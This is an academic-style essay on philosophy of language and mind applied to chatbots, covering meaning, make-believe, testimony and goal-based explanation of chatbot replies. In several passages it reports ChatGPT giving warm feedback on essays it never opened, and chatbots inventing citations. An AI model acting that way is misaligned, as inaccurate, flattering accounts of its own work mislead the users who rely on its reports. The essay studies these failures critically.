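Reading generously can also mislead people. Ostertag (2023), in *Meaning by Courtesy*, responds to a proposal to train language models on the academic writing of a few authors and use the models to draft papers and generate ideas. He grants that the sample texts look coherent and seem to contain new ideas, but argues that readers supply the coherence and novelty themselves, because no one with communicative intentions produced the text. Readers assume by default that a text was written in good faith, so they tend to trust it and expect its statements to fit together. This assumption is misplaced when a model produced the text, and Ostertag warns that it can cause readers to miss falsehoods and contradictions.

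Suppose a summary of *The Ferry Accounts* says that the narrator's father owned the boat, and later that her uncle sold his boat. A reader who assumes a competent author may conclude that there were two boats, or that the father gave his to the uncle. That guess is sensible if a person wrote the summary after reading the essay, because the essay's details probably fit together. But if a model assembled the summary from patterns in other stories, the reader has explained away a contradiction she should have noticed.

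Ostertag presents this as an argument and does not measure how many errors readers miss. The same default assumption also leads readers to miss mistakes in papers written by people. His warning doesn't depend on the claim that generated text is meaningless. Someone who thinks the sentences are meaningful but often false has just as much reason to worry that readers trust them too easily. Guinzburg noticed what ChatGPT's comments had left out only because she had written the essay herself.

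### The hypothetical author

*Texts Without Authors*, a literary theory essay on machine-written literature, distinguishes three kinds of text. *King Lear* is a traditional text, because a person with intentions wrote it. Rocks that the wind happened to arrange into a verse of Shakespeare would be an illusory text, which only looks like a text. If an artist photographed the rocks and invited an audience to read the verse, it would become an artificial text. It would count as a text because a curator presented it as one, even though no author gave it meaning. One of the essay's examples of an artificial text is *ReRites*, twelve volumes of machine-generated poetry that David Jhave Johnston arranged and edited.

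Theories that depend on what the author meant can't explain the meaning of an artificial text. *Texts Without Authors* considers six leading theories of literary meaning and keeps two. According to conventionalism, the conventions of the language determine what a work means. According to the other theory, which the essay prefers, a work means whatever an informed audience would most reasonably suppose an ideal author, with full command of the language, meant by it.

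One of the essay's examples is Stephen Marche's *Death of an Author*, a detective novella he wrote almost entirely with models such as ChatGPT. Its hero, a literary critic investigating a novelist's murder, becomes entangled with a company that makes language models, so the novella is partly about how it was made. The essay argues that linguistic conventions alone can't account for this further meaning, but that readers can find it by imagining an ideal author. The example is a weak test of a theory about texts without authors, though, because Marche chose what to publish, and readers may instead have worked out what he meant.

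On the hypothetical-author theory, a reader can be wrong about what a machine-written text means. Someone who reads *Animal Farm* as an allegory of the 2016 American election is mistaken, because Orwell's book is decades older. Someone who took the answer about flying mammals to be about cricket bats would also be mistaken, because no competent author would have meant that. On the ersatz account there would be no mistake. But the essay is about literary meaning, such as the political meaning of a story about farm animals, and assumes that the story's sentences already have their ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this for sentences from a model, so answering them with this theory requires an argument that it also applies to ordinary word meaning.

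It is also unclear who the curator of an ordinary chatbot answer would be. The company has not seen the answer, and the user is its reader. If the user forwards it to a friend, she has presented it as a text, but it would be odd if the words had no meaning until she forwarded them.

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also gives an important role to the people who adopt a text. In his view, people mostly use models to generate fictitious examples of the kind of language the models' makers consider appropriate, and these fictions can have real effects when people adopt them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) replies that adopting a text need not change what kind of thing it is, though it may mean that a person or institution now checks and corrects it.

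### Whether readers are pretending

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends in detail the idea that readers pretend. He describes chatbot output as "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful" and bases his account on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. In Walton's theory, players use real objects as props, and the props' features help determine what players should imagine. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger whatever the farmer intended. Walton also imagined cracks in a rock that spell out a story about three bears, which people could read and enjoy although no one wrote it.

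Some games of make-believe help people talk about the real world. Someone who says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine Italy as a boot, but the purpose is to say where Crotone is. Mallory thinks people often use chatbots this way. They imagine a character is answering their questions, and they do so to learn about the world.

Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating what users typed and asking simple questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought ELIZA could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory replies that if the secretary had believed she was talking to an artificial person, she would presumably also have believed she was one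 of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she wanted privacy because the conversation was personal. The anecdote doesn't show what she believed, so it can't establish either interpretation.

Mallory also argues that if people are not pretending to deal with agents, they must really believe they are, which would be mass delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale. But Klein could take the names of the camps to refer without having any view about GPT-5's mind, and someone could hold an ordinary false belief about a chatbot without being deluded. Mallory himself accepts that some people are not pretending, such as a person who argues with a bot on Twitter and thinks it is human.

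Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) suggest in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbot users pretend that outputs are assertions, but need not be conscious of pretending. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there is not thinking about the fiction that a hunter is in the sky, but could recognize it if challenged. On this account, people who ask a chatbot for a train route could also recognize their pretence, though most would deny that they were playing a game. The pretence lets them treat the chatbot's answer as a claim about the world and decide whether to believe it.

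They accept this account of statements for the sake of argument but deny that it works for apologies. A person who apologizes takes responsibility and commits to doing better, so pretending that a chatbot has apologized only lets the user imagine things about the chatbot. ChatGPT's apology to Guinzburg fits this analysis. She could learn nothing about her essays by imagining that ChatGPT was sorry, although she could still check its accompanying explanation of which websites it could open.

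### From make-believe to delusion

People who say the same thing about a chatbot can hold very different attitudes toward the claim. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that a person who says a chatbot is conscious may have. They differ in whether the person only makes the claim or also reasons and acts as if it were true, and in whether the person would keep the attitude given evidence against the claim. The table applies these attitudes to the claim "The chatbot understood my story."

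| Attitude | Why someone might say it |
|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | An advertiser wants customers and would quickly retract it |
| Conformist affirmation | A survey participant thinks it is the expected answer |
| Allegiance affirmation | A member of a fan forum wants to show support for the group |
| Imaginative affirmation | A user imagines it to make the conversation more enjoyable |
| Acceptance | A user plans and acts as if it were true without judging that it is |
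| In-between belief | A user says it sincerely, but her automatic associations don't fit |
| Unbiased belief | A newcomer infers it from the conversation and would give it up if the evidence went against it |
| Biased belief | A lonely user wants it to be true and explains away the evidence |
| Non-bizarre delusion | A user is convinced despite overwhelming evidence, and the conviction harms her life |
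| Bizarre delusion | A user's conviction belongs to a fantastical set of beliefs, for example that the chatbot is a god |

Peters says that much of the discussion also applies to other ways of treating AI systems as human. The discussion applies well to belief, because saying that a chatbot believes something credits it with a mental state. It applies less well to reference. Peters can treat stubborn belief in a chatbot's consciousness as a sign of bias because most experts see little or no evidence that chatbots are conscious. Philosophers have no such agreement about reference, so a reader who learns how a model works and still thinks that its word "Madrid" refers to the city may simply have found Koch's argument convincing. The categories for delusion also have little use here, since it is hard to see how this belief could seriously harm anyone.

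Imaginative affirmation is the closest of the ten to what people usually call make-believe, and it may describe some users of companion chatbots well. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that people imagine such systems as having lives of their own, including things they do when no one is looking. But according to Peters, what a person affirms only in imagination does not guide her practical plans. Someone who catches the F train because a chatbot recommended it has let the answer guide her plans. If she treats the words as a competent speaker's directions without judging that they are, her attitude is acceptance. Scientists similarly use Newton's mechanics as a good approximation without believing it is true.

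She may also have no attitude towards the source of the words. She believes that the F train goes to West 4th Street, but may never have considered whether a competent speaker told her so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say only that readers "effectively" pretend, which could mean that readers interpret the text as a pretender would, whatever their state of mind. This weaker claim is easier to accept, but it gives less reason to expect that readers would withdraw the attribution if someone explained how the text was made.

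A retraction also would not show that someone had been pretending. A newcomer who sincerely believed that a chatbot understood her might give up the belief when she learned more, which is what Peters calls unbiased belief. She would have changed her mind, unlike a pretender, who knew all along that the chatbot did not understand. People might also agree that the words are meaningless because they think an expert expects them to, which would be conformist affirmation. Observing whether they kept checking the chatbot's answers and calling some of them false would be more informative.

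Marcus partly fits the prediction. He knows how language models work, and he took back the word "lie", but he still called much of their output untrue. Stone and Stojnić also know how the text is made, yet they argue that it has meaning. The comparison with the ant may therefore hold when readers attribute intentions but not when they attribute meaning.

Stone and Stojnić add that if meaning without the right intention were an illusion, the meaning of some human messages would be an illusion too. They imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for a child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who then tests a patient at four. The nurse is wrong about what the doctor meant, but it would be bizarre to call it a mistake to find any meaning in the message. The example distinguishes an illusion about what the speaker meant from an illusion about what the sentence means. But as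 with slips of the tongue, the doctor did intend the words to mean something, though they were intended for the child.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

In the forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), the pseudonymous writer TsviBT argues that people care about the thinking behind words as well as their meaning. Two people could publish identical texts after thinking in different ways, and a reader would have reason to respond to them differently. Someone who gives testimony stakes some reputation on what they say, so others can track how reliable they are. Others can also ask them follow-up questions and trace a claim to its source. For example, if Carol and Bob both accuse Alice of dishonesty but each is relying on Eve, there is only one witness. According to TsviBT, a model's text has no one behind it who could give testimony in this way.

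This argument doesn't depend on whether the words have meaning. Guinzburg's follow-up questions got fluent replies but no reliable account of what had happened. Yet part of the essay describes the chatbots of 2025 better than some newer systems, which can run experiments and correct their own work. A user can also keep track of which subjects a model handles well, as she would for a person. It is harder to say what a model would lose by being wrong. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* also argues that a person who publishes a model's text as their own has not given their own testimony, even if models turn out to have minds. This is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on a theory of what models are.

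One reader of the essay objected with an analogy to live-action role-play, in which people act out characters who have no real reputations to protect. In one game, the characters learned to cast powerful spells by solving a logic puzzle together. The example suggests that good reasoning can come from a character who is not giving testimony, but a reader who wants to rely on the result needs some other reason to trust it.

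### True beliefs from meaningless text

A pocket calculator may be a model for this other kind of trust. Mallory points out that no one intended the particular digits on its screen, and that it does not know the numeral system. People can still gain knowledge from it because the digits, read in the usual way, reliably match the results of correct arithmetic. People can also read the letters a Ouija board picks out, but those letters have no such reliable connection with the facts.

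A language model could have a weaker connection of the same kind. People who knew about bats wrote about them, and training made the model reproduce many of the patterns in their writing. A reader who interprets the output by the conventions those writers used can therefore often learn what they knew. People correct their statements when the facts contradict them, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* adds that a model's training history supports its answers only if the effects of those corrections survive training. On this view, learning from a model would be more like relying on an instrument than believing a witness.

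A defender of machine meaning can object that this makes the reader's contribution too important. If a model's sentences are usually true when people read them as English but not when they read them by some other code, that is a fact about the sentences, whoever reads them. Cappelen and Dever could use this fact to argue that the English reading is correct. But a sign can be reliable without being language, as tree rings are a reliable sign of a tree's age. Mallory thinks people can also learn from fiction, and for that reason rejects the principle that a chatbot's words mean whatever would give readers the most knowledge.

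Even if a user's belief is true, she may hold it for a bad reason. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask whether someone who wrongly thinks that a chatbot has asserted something is still justified in believing it, and leave the question open. The answer may depend on how testimony works. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes two views. One is that a hearer is entitled to believe what she is told unless there is a reason not to. If so, a user who treats a chatbot's answer as testimony may not have that entitlement. The other is that testimony needs no special rule, so she can rely on ordinary evidence, such as how often similar answers have been right. On either view, a user who has checked many of a chatbot's answers about trains has a better reason to trust it than one who trusts it because it sounds like a helpful person.

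### Citations to works that do not exist

On the ersatz account, the complaint that a chatbot has invented a citation means that if a competent speaker had written the same words, they would have been citing an article that does not exist. The reader can still search for the article, fail to find it and reject the answer. But she can't say that the chatbot referred wrongly or made a false statement, except within the pretence that a competent speaker wrote the words.

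The pretence also helps explain why the error is so easy to miss. Competent scholars cite works that exist, so a reader who treats the text as a scholar's work already expects the article to be real. Choosing the most useful interpretation of the title won't help her, because the title may be perfectly clear even though the article doesn't exist. A name that refers to nothing is a serious fault in a list of sources, but it does no harm in the novella *Death of an Author*, because readers know the book is fiction and don't expect the murdered novelist, Peggy Firmin, to have lived.

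*Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training should preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than exact wording or the identity of sources. If so, a model could be reliable about what people usually say about bats but unreliable about who said it and where. The invented lines about Instagram would fit this prediction, since they sounded like a personal essay but were not in Guinzburg's.

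Stone and Stojnić note that invented citations have damaged prominent legal cases and government reports. A lawyer who copies an invented citation into a court filing tells the court that the cited case exists, and that claim is false even if the chatbot's words meant nothing.

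## Explaining text by the goals it seems to serve

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that bats can. She takes the reply as an attempt to answer her question, which helps her work out that "bats" refers to the animals rather than the sports equipment. She has also explained why the reply appeared, because she assumes the chatbot wrote it to answer her. Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of explanation teleological, or goal-based, because it explains behaviour by the goal it serves. A goal is nearly always about something, and whoever has the goal seems to have that thing in mind. Explaining a useful answer by its goal could therefore lead a reader to believe that the chatbot is thinking about its subject.

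### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, she assumes it will do the job its makers built it for. Anyone who sets an alarm clock for six expects it to ring at six, even without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

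DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes Dennett's instructions for the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can predict this way that it will move a threatened queen, which she could never work out from the electronics. To explain a move Deep Blue has already made, she reverses the procedure and looks for beliefs and desires that would make the move sensible, as Clarke describes in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*.

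In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) defines desires, like beliefs, as states directed at some state of affairs. So a player who says that Deep Blue wants to save its queen credits it with a state about the queen, though she need not mean this literally. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the thing is really like, but interpretationists think that the success of such explanations can make the beliefs real. DeVita worries that the vocabulary misleads people whatever they intend by it. Saying that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to find dust may be useful, but it suggests a psychological state that the machine probably lacks.

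Readers can also take the design stance toward chatbots. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* discusses the remark that GPT is just a text predictor. The remark correctly describes what developers made GPT to do, but "just" adds the claim that no other way of understanding GPT is worthwhile. Another post, *tools agents and sycophantic things*, recommends switching between the design and intentional stances, or mixing them, depending on what one wants to predict.

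The design stance fits a chatbot less well than an alarm clock, because the chatbot's developers did not decide what each part of the network is for. An explanation that cites training therefore covers both the developers' purposes and how the network got its weights.

### Goals before beliefs

Dennett's intentional stance starts with beliefs and desires. In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), the psychologists Csibra and Gergely argued that children can explain actions by goals before they understand beliefs. They begin with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" cites only the result of crossing, while "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes a desire to the chicken.

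Their evidence comes from cartoons in which a small circle repeatedly jumps over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Once infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle. Infants of nine and twelve months then looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it took a new, straight path. Psychologists treat longer looking as a sign that an infant did not expect what happened. Although the infants had seen only jumps, they seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available route.

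Csibra and Gergely conclude that the infants had linked the action, the goal and the physical circumstances. Under their principle of rational action, a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances. Jumping satisfies the principle when there is an obstacle but not when the way is clear. The infant needs to know that the rectangle is in the way, but she does not need to think of the circle as knowing this. Csibra and Gergely call this way of explaining behaviour the teleological stance.

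Adults who watch the same cartoon tend to say that the circle wants to reach the other circle and thinks it cannot pass through the rectangle. According to Csibra and Gergely, the observer first finds a goal that makes the action reasonable, then attributes to the agent a desire that represents that goal and beliefs that represent the relevant circumstances.

Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that the experiments cannot rule out that infants attribute desires from the start. Part of their argument against this is that other signs that children understand mental states appear only at age two or three. They also got similar results after removing signs of life from the cartoon, such as a shape starting to move by itself.

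Clarke accepts that people ascribe goals but doubts that they always infer them. In a 2013 study, three-month-old babies adjusted their posture within about 100 milliseconds of a caretaker starting to pick them up. By one estimate, just identifying a speech sound takes 125 to 167 milliseconds, so the babies had little time to infer a goal from the circumstances. Clarke allows that they might have responded to some detail of the movement rather than to its goal. Reading is slower, so these timings do not apply to reading a chatbot's replies. But if people often just see what an action is for, a reader may also find the purpose of a reply obvious before she has considered how a machine produced it.

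### From the goal to its object

Together, these ideas suggest why a reader might think that a chatbot has a particular essay in mind. The explanation below is a reconstruction, because Dennett was concerned with predicting behaviour and Csibra and Gergely with how children develop, and neither account explained why people take a machine's words to refer to things.

Suppose a user uploads a story called *The Ferry Accounts* and asks for advice. The chatbot recommends cutting the last page because the sale of the boat has already ended the story.

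1. Cutting the page would be a sensible way to improve the essay. The user explains the reply by that goal: the chatbot wrote it to help with *The Ferry Accounts*.
2. The goal, as she describes it, mentions *The Ferry Accounts*.
3. She treats the goal as a desire. The chatbot wants to help with *The Ferry Accounts*, and it believes that the last page is unnecessary.
4. A desire to help with an essay is about the essay, so she credits the chatbot with thoughts about *The Ferry Accounts*.

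None of these steps requires her to find out whether the chatbot has opened the file. The first and third correspond to Csibra and Gergely's two stages, and the fourth follows from Frankish's definition of desire. The second step is new to this reconstruction, as is the observation that a reader can go through all four without considering causal contact.

The third step is the least secure. A thermostat in a nursery is there to keep the nursery warm, but hardly anyone thinks it has thoughts about the nursery. At the first step, only the person giving the explanation has to represent the nursery or the essay. Something more must lead her to think that the machine itself represents the goal.

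Csibra and Gergely give two reasons why children start to ascribe mental states, and both apply better to chatbots than to thermostats. One is that actual circumstances can't explain what someone does because of a false belief. If the chatbot recommends cutting a wedding scene that is not in the essay, the advice makes no sense as a response to the real essay, but it would if the chatbot thinks there is a wedding. Csibra and Gergely compare this with introducing imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take the square root of every real number. A child who allows for states of affairs that exist only in the agent's mind can similarly explain actions that would otherwise look irrational.

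The other reason is that people can influence an agent with beliefs by informing it, promising it things or pleading with it. Without the idea of belief, they could only change its physical surroundings, for example by putting an obstacle in its way. Users influence chatbots almost entirely by telling them things. If a user writes that there is no wedding in the essay and gets better advice, they have good practical reasons to describe this as correcting a belief.

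The first step also leaves a choice open, because many goals fit the same behaviour. In Clarke's example, Bob takes some biscuits from a tin. He may have wanted the biscuits, wanted whatever was in the tin, or taken them by accident. Similarly, the goal of the advice about the last page could be to improve the essay, to please its author or to resemble what an editor would write. In a 2024 paper quoted in an eCampusOntario textbook, Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues say that the goal of language models is "to provide a normal-seeming response to a prompt". This description does not mention any essay, so a reader who accepted it could follow the remaining steps and conclude only that the chatbot had thoughts about prompts and responses.

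Even if the reconstruction is right, it cannot explain why readers take the words to refer to things. The user must already understand the reply as being about *The Ferry Accounts* before she can see it as advice on the essay. The reconstruction could explain why she then takes the chatbot itself to be referring to the essay. A reader can also understand the words as referring without taking this further step, as Klein did with the names of the camps.

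### When the file does not open

The user can explain the advice about the last page by supposing that the chatbot wants to improve the essay, has read it, and thinks the last page repeats what the reader already knows. The user can also explain the advice by the chatbot's training. After training on writing advice and raters' preferences, specific and encouraging advice is a likely continuation of a request followed by an essay, and the essay's own words make the boat a likely topic.

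If the file opens, the user would expect roughly the same reply under either explanation, so good advice does not favour one over the other. Suppose instead that the file fails to open and the network receives only the title and the request. A rational agent that wanted to help and realized it had no essay would say so and ask the user to paste in the text, rather than recommend cutting a last page it had not read.

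The training-based explanation predicts that the chatbot will probably admit the failure if the software passes on an error message and developers have trained the network on conversations in which such a message leads to an admission. With neither, the chatbot will probably give advice, because that is what usually follows a request for advice. It might praise the essay's restraint and add details that suit the title, such as a river, a ledger or a father who worked on the boats.

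Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT followed the second pattern, since ChatGPT commented warmly on essays it had not opened. The goal-based explanation can still account for this if we change the goal or add a false belief. Perhaps ChatGPT wanted to please her, though that desire would be about Guinzburg and would give no reason to think ChatGPT had any thoughts about the essays' contents. Or perhaps it wanted to help and falsely believed it had read them. But if we can change the goals and beliefs after every surprising reply, the explanation will fit any conversation, so it will predict nothing.

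An admission of failure would not establish the goal-based explanation either, since training can also produce such an admission. A more informative test would block the file many times and pass on the error message only half the time. An agent that wanted to help should notice the missing essay in both cases. If the chatbot admits the failure only when there is a message, the result favors the training-based explanation. If it admits the failure every time, either explanation could be right, because developers may have trained it to check whether it has received a file.

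### Choosing which belief to ascribe

The reconstruction assumes that people ascribe mental states that explain what they observe. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*. Someone who sees Sally emptying her fruit basket in search of her keys would naturally say that she thinks the keys might be in it. Saying that she believes she owns a fruit basket would also be true, but much less natural.

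The experimenters showed 41 Americans animations of a player crossing a grid to reach a treasure chest. Locked doors blocked the way, and some of the keys were hidden in boxes. The design had 18 scenarios, although the description of the procedure mentions 21. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. The experimenters used only plausible statements because they expected people to prefer true statements to false ones and wanted to find out what else mattered.

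Ying and colleagues compared the rankings with a computer model that scored each statement, *s*, on three qualities. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, given what the player had done and what the observer could see. Informativity was how much the statement would tell a listener who could see the grid but had drawn no conclusions from the player's moves. The third quality, causal relevance, depended on whether the belief would have made a difference to the moves:

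necessity = P(different moves | do(*s* is false))

sufficiency = P(the same moves | do(*s* is true))

As in Pearl's notation, "do" marks an intervention, in this case an imagined change to the player's belief. The model combined the two values with N, the probability that the player would hold the belief before making the moves:

causal relevance = [(1 − N) × necessity]ᵃ × [N × sufficiency]ᵇ

The exponents *a* and *b* are weights that the researchers adjusted to fit the rankings. If the player was certain to have the belief, N is 1 and the score is zero. For example, the belief that an opened box is empty scores zero as an explanation, even if it is true. The belief that a blue key is in box 1 scores well if the player walks to box 1 and needs a blue key.

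Causal relevance alone had a correlation of 0.81 with people's average rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Accuracy alone reached 0.36 and informativity 0.43. Those two together reached 0.68, and adding them to causal relevance raised its correlation only to 0.82. For comparison, the average rankings from two halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.94 with each other.

The experimenters had left out the plainly false statements, so the low figure for accuracy does not mean that people are indifferent to truth. They also told participants to consider which statements felt natural "when you see the player's actions", which may have favoured causal relevance. In many scenarios, ranking the statements by causal relevance gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy and informativity together.

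The result suggests that once the user with the essay is willing to ascribe beliefs to the chatbot, she will say it thinks the last page is unnecessary, not that it believes the essay has a title. The belief about the last page better explains the chatbot's advice, which concerns that page. But participants had to describe the player's beliefs, so the experiment cannot show that people become willing to ascribe beliefs to something because those beliefs explain its behavior well.

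### Beliefs about things an agent has not seen

If people are careful about what an agent could have perceived, the user should hesitate at the third step until she knows whether the file opened. In *Principles of belief acquisition. How we read other minds*, Pascarelli, Quarona and colleagues (2024) found that people are sometimes careless about this. They randomly assigned 210 people to six experiments, all based on a task Ágnes Kovács and colleagues introduced in 2010.

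Participants watched films in which a smurf puts a ball on a table and the ball rolls behind a screen. The ball either stays there or rolls away. After the smurf leaves, the ball may move again. The smurf then returns and the screen drops. Participants had to press a button as soon as they saw the ball. When they expected no ball, they pressed faster if the smurf had reason to expect one than if it did not. Pascarelli and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep track of the smurf's belief without being told to.

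In the second experiment, the smurf turned its back before the ball moved behind the screen. The difference in response times was just as clear as when the smurf had watched. In another experiment, participants also answered questions about what the smurf thought. When its back had been turned, 61% of the answers treated it as if it had watched, compared with 76% when it had watched. Chance would give 50%. But the difference in response times in that experiment did not meet the researchers' threshold for a reliable effect.

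Two further experiments tested whether people track an agent's beliefs only if it can act on the object. The smurf was confined to a transparent cage. Participants again seemed to keep track of its beliefs when they expected no ball. But when they expected a ball, they were slower if the smurf expected it too, the opposite of what we would expect if they were tracking its beliefs. Pascarelli and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the cage experiments. Jason Low and colleagues had earlier found that people stopped tracking the beliefs of an agent who visibly could not act, so the question remains open.

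These results give only limited support to the claim that readers ignore causal contact. The smurf had itself placed the ball on the table, so it had been in contact with the ball and lacked only information about where the ball went next. Some researchers think that response times in this task reflect incidental features of the films, though a direct test of one such explanation did not support it. Pascarelli and colleagues suggest that people may use the rule of thumb that those near an event usually have correct beliefs about its basic features. A user might apply a similar rule to a chatbot when the uploaded file appears in the same window as the reply, but these experiments did not test judgments about chatbots.

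### Having a purpose and being explained by it

People can say what a thing is for without thinking that its purpose explains why it is the way it is. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe tested the two judgements separately in four online experiments with 3,136 participants in all. In one story, a town has metal tubes that someone designed as drinking straws, but the townspeople agree to use them only as wind chimes. Some participants rated whether the tubes are for making music in the wind, and others rated whether the tubes are the way they are so that they can make music.

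On a scale from 0 to 7, 800 participants rated the original purpose higher than the new one as an explanation, with averages of 4.92 and 3.09. When the question was what the objects are for, the new purpose scored slightly higher, at 4.36 against 3.88. Later experiments examined what makes people accept a new purpose. Ratings rose from 2.96 to 4.18 when everybody used the objects for it, from 3.22 to 3.91 when everybody agreed that they should, and from 2.49 to 3.91 when the objects were good at it. In the last experiment, it made no reliable difference whether an object's inner make-up suited its new purpose.

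The user could therefore agree that chatbots are for giving advice, since people use them for it and they are often good at it, but deny that this explains any particular sentence. She would not then be taking the first step of the reconstruction. The comparison with the tubes is imperfect because giving advice is partly an original purpose of chatbots, which developers train to be helpful. Joo and colleagues also asked about objects' features, and people may judge behaviour differently. Still, their results show that asking people what a chatbot is for would not reveal how they explain its replies.

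### Other accounts of the habit

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with an opening. Most viewers described a story about characters who chased, fought and hid. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, later work has confirmed that simple patterns of motion can give an impression of life and purpose. On one account of the habit, such motion triggers the impression directly, before the viewer looks for a goal. But the infants who expected the circle to take the shortest path did so even when it showed no signs of life, so these cues cannot be the whole explanation. Text also doesn't move, although a chatbot's quick, relevant replies might have a similar effect.

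The oldest account in computing is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to overrate programs that converse, which Douglas Hofstadter described in 1995. Users of ELIZA had told Weizenbaum that they felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that the effect arises because only people produced open-ended, responsive language for most of history, so we have learned to assume a mind behind it.

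On this account, wording should matter as well as fluency. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) identifies expressions that suggest an inner life, such as claims to think, reflect or experience something. ChatGPT's promise to read Guinzburg's work with an eye for voice and craft is an example. Few people would think a sympathetic editor had written the more accurate version that Stone and Stojnić propose, which tells users they will get a summary of the statistical patterns that distinguish their writing from other text on the internet.

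Anthropomorphism is the tendency to credit non-human things with human characteristics. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why it is stronger in some people and situations than in others. The first is that people draw on what they know about human beings, especially when a thing resembles a human and they have no better knowledge of how it works. The other two are a strong need to understand or predict the thing and a lack of human company. The need to predict overlaps with Dennett's view, because it gives someone a reason to adopt the intentional stance.

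These accounts differ from the goal-based one in what they explain and in what they predict about readers' responses if only one feature of the advice changed. A goal of improving *The Ferry Accounts* determines what the mind behind the advice is thinking about, which a tendency to find a mind behind fluent words does not do by itself. The table applies each account to chatbots, although Heider and Simmel and Epley and colleagues did not write about chatbots.

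| Change | Goal-based explanation | Cues of motion and timing | ELIZA effect | Three-factor theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice stays fluent and friendly but no longer makes sense for the essay | Fewer thoughts about the essay ascribed | No change | Little change | Possibly more, if the reader is anxious to understand the odd reply |
| The same good advice appears as a bare list of edits, without "I" or "I think" | Little change | No change | Fewer | Fewer, since the text seems less human |
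| The reader gets the finished advice on paper | Little change | Fewer | Little change if the wording is the same | Little change |
| The reader is lonely | No change | No change | No change | More |

The first row is the clearest test, because the goal-based account and the three-factor theory could predict opposite results there. A mixed result would not be surprising, since a reader might infer a mind behind the words from their fluency and then use the apparent goal to decide what that mind is thinking about.

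Another experiment would test whether people go from ascribing a goal to ascribing a desire. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) have built a platform that pairs the same behaviour of a simulated robot with explanations in terms of mental states, goals or mechanisms. If people who read only about the robot's goals ascribed as many beliefs to it as people who read about its mental states, they would be taking that step unprompted. If they ascribed no more beliefs than people who read about its mechanisms, explaining behaviour by a goal would not be enough to make them ascribe thoughts.

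## Belief, and whether a good explanation makes it real

A user who gets good advice about the last page of *The Ferry Accounts* may explain the advice by saying that the chatbot believes the page is unnecessary. Psychologists can study how she arrives at this explanation, but whether she is right depends on what it takes to have a belief. Some philosophers hold that something has a belief if attributing that belief to it explains its behavior well enough.

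### Interpretationism

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald adopt interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view comes from the American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Lederman and Mahowald consider an explanation good if its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to work out.

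Someone could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. This explanation is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, because we can only tell when an apple wants to fall by watching it fall. Saying that a friend bought coffee because she wanted some is a much better explanation. It predicts that she will not want more after several cups but may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

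Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes interpretationism using an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what a person believes and desires. On this version, the best judgement about someone's beliefs, made in ideal conditions, always matches the truth about them. Ordinary readers can fail to meet that standard, so interpretationism doesn't make beliefs depend on what any actual observer thinks. An interpretationist therefore can't find out whether a chatbot has beliefs by counting the users who think so. For example, if someone talked with ELIZA for an hour and concluded that it had beliefs, Lederman and Mahowald would say she was wrong, because describing ELIZA as a table of stock replies better predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes.

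The view is attractive because it lets us ascribe beliefs without knowing what is inside a believer. Ancient people correctly ascribed beliefs to one another even though they were wrong about how bodies work. Aliens with a completely different anatomy could have beliefs if they behaved much as we do.

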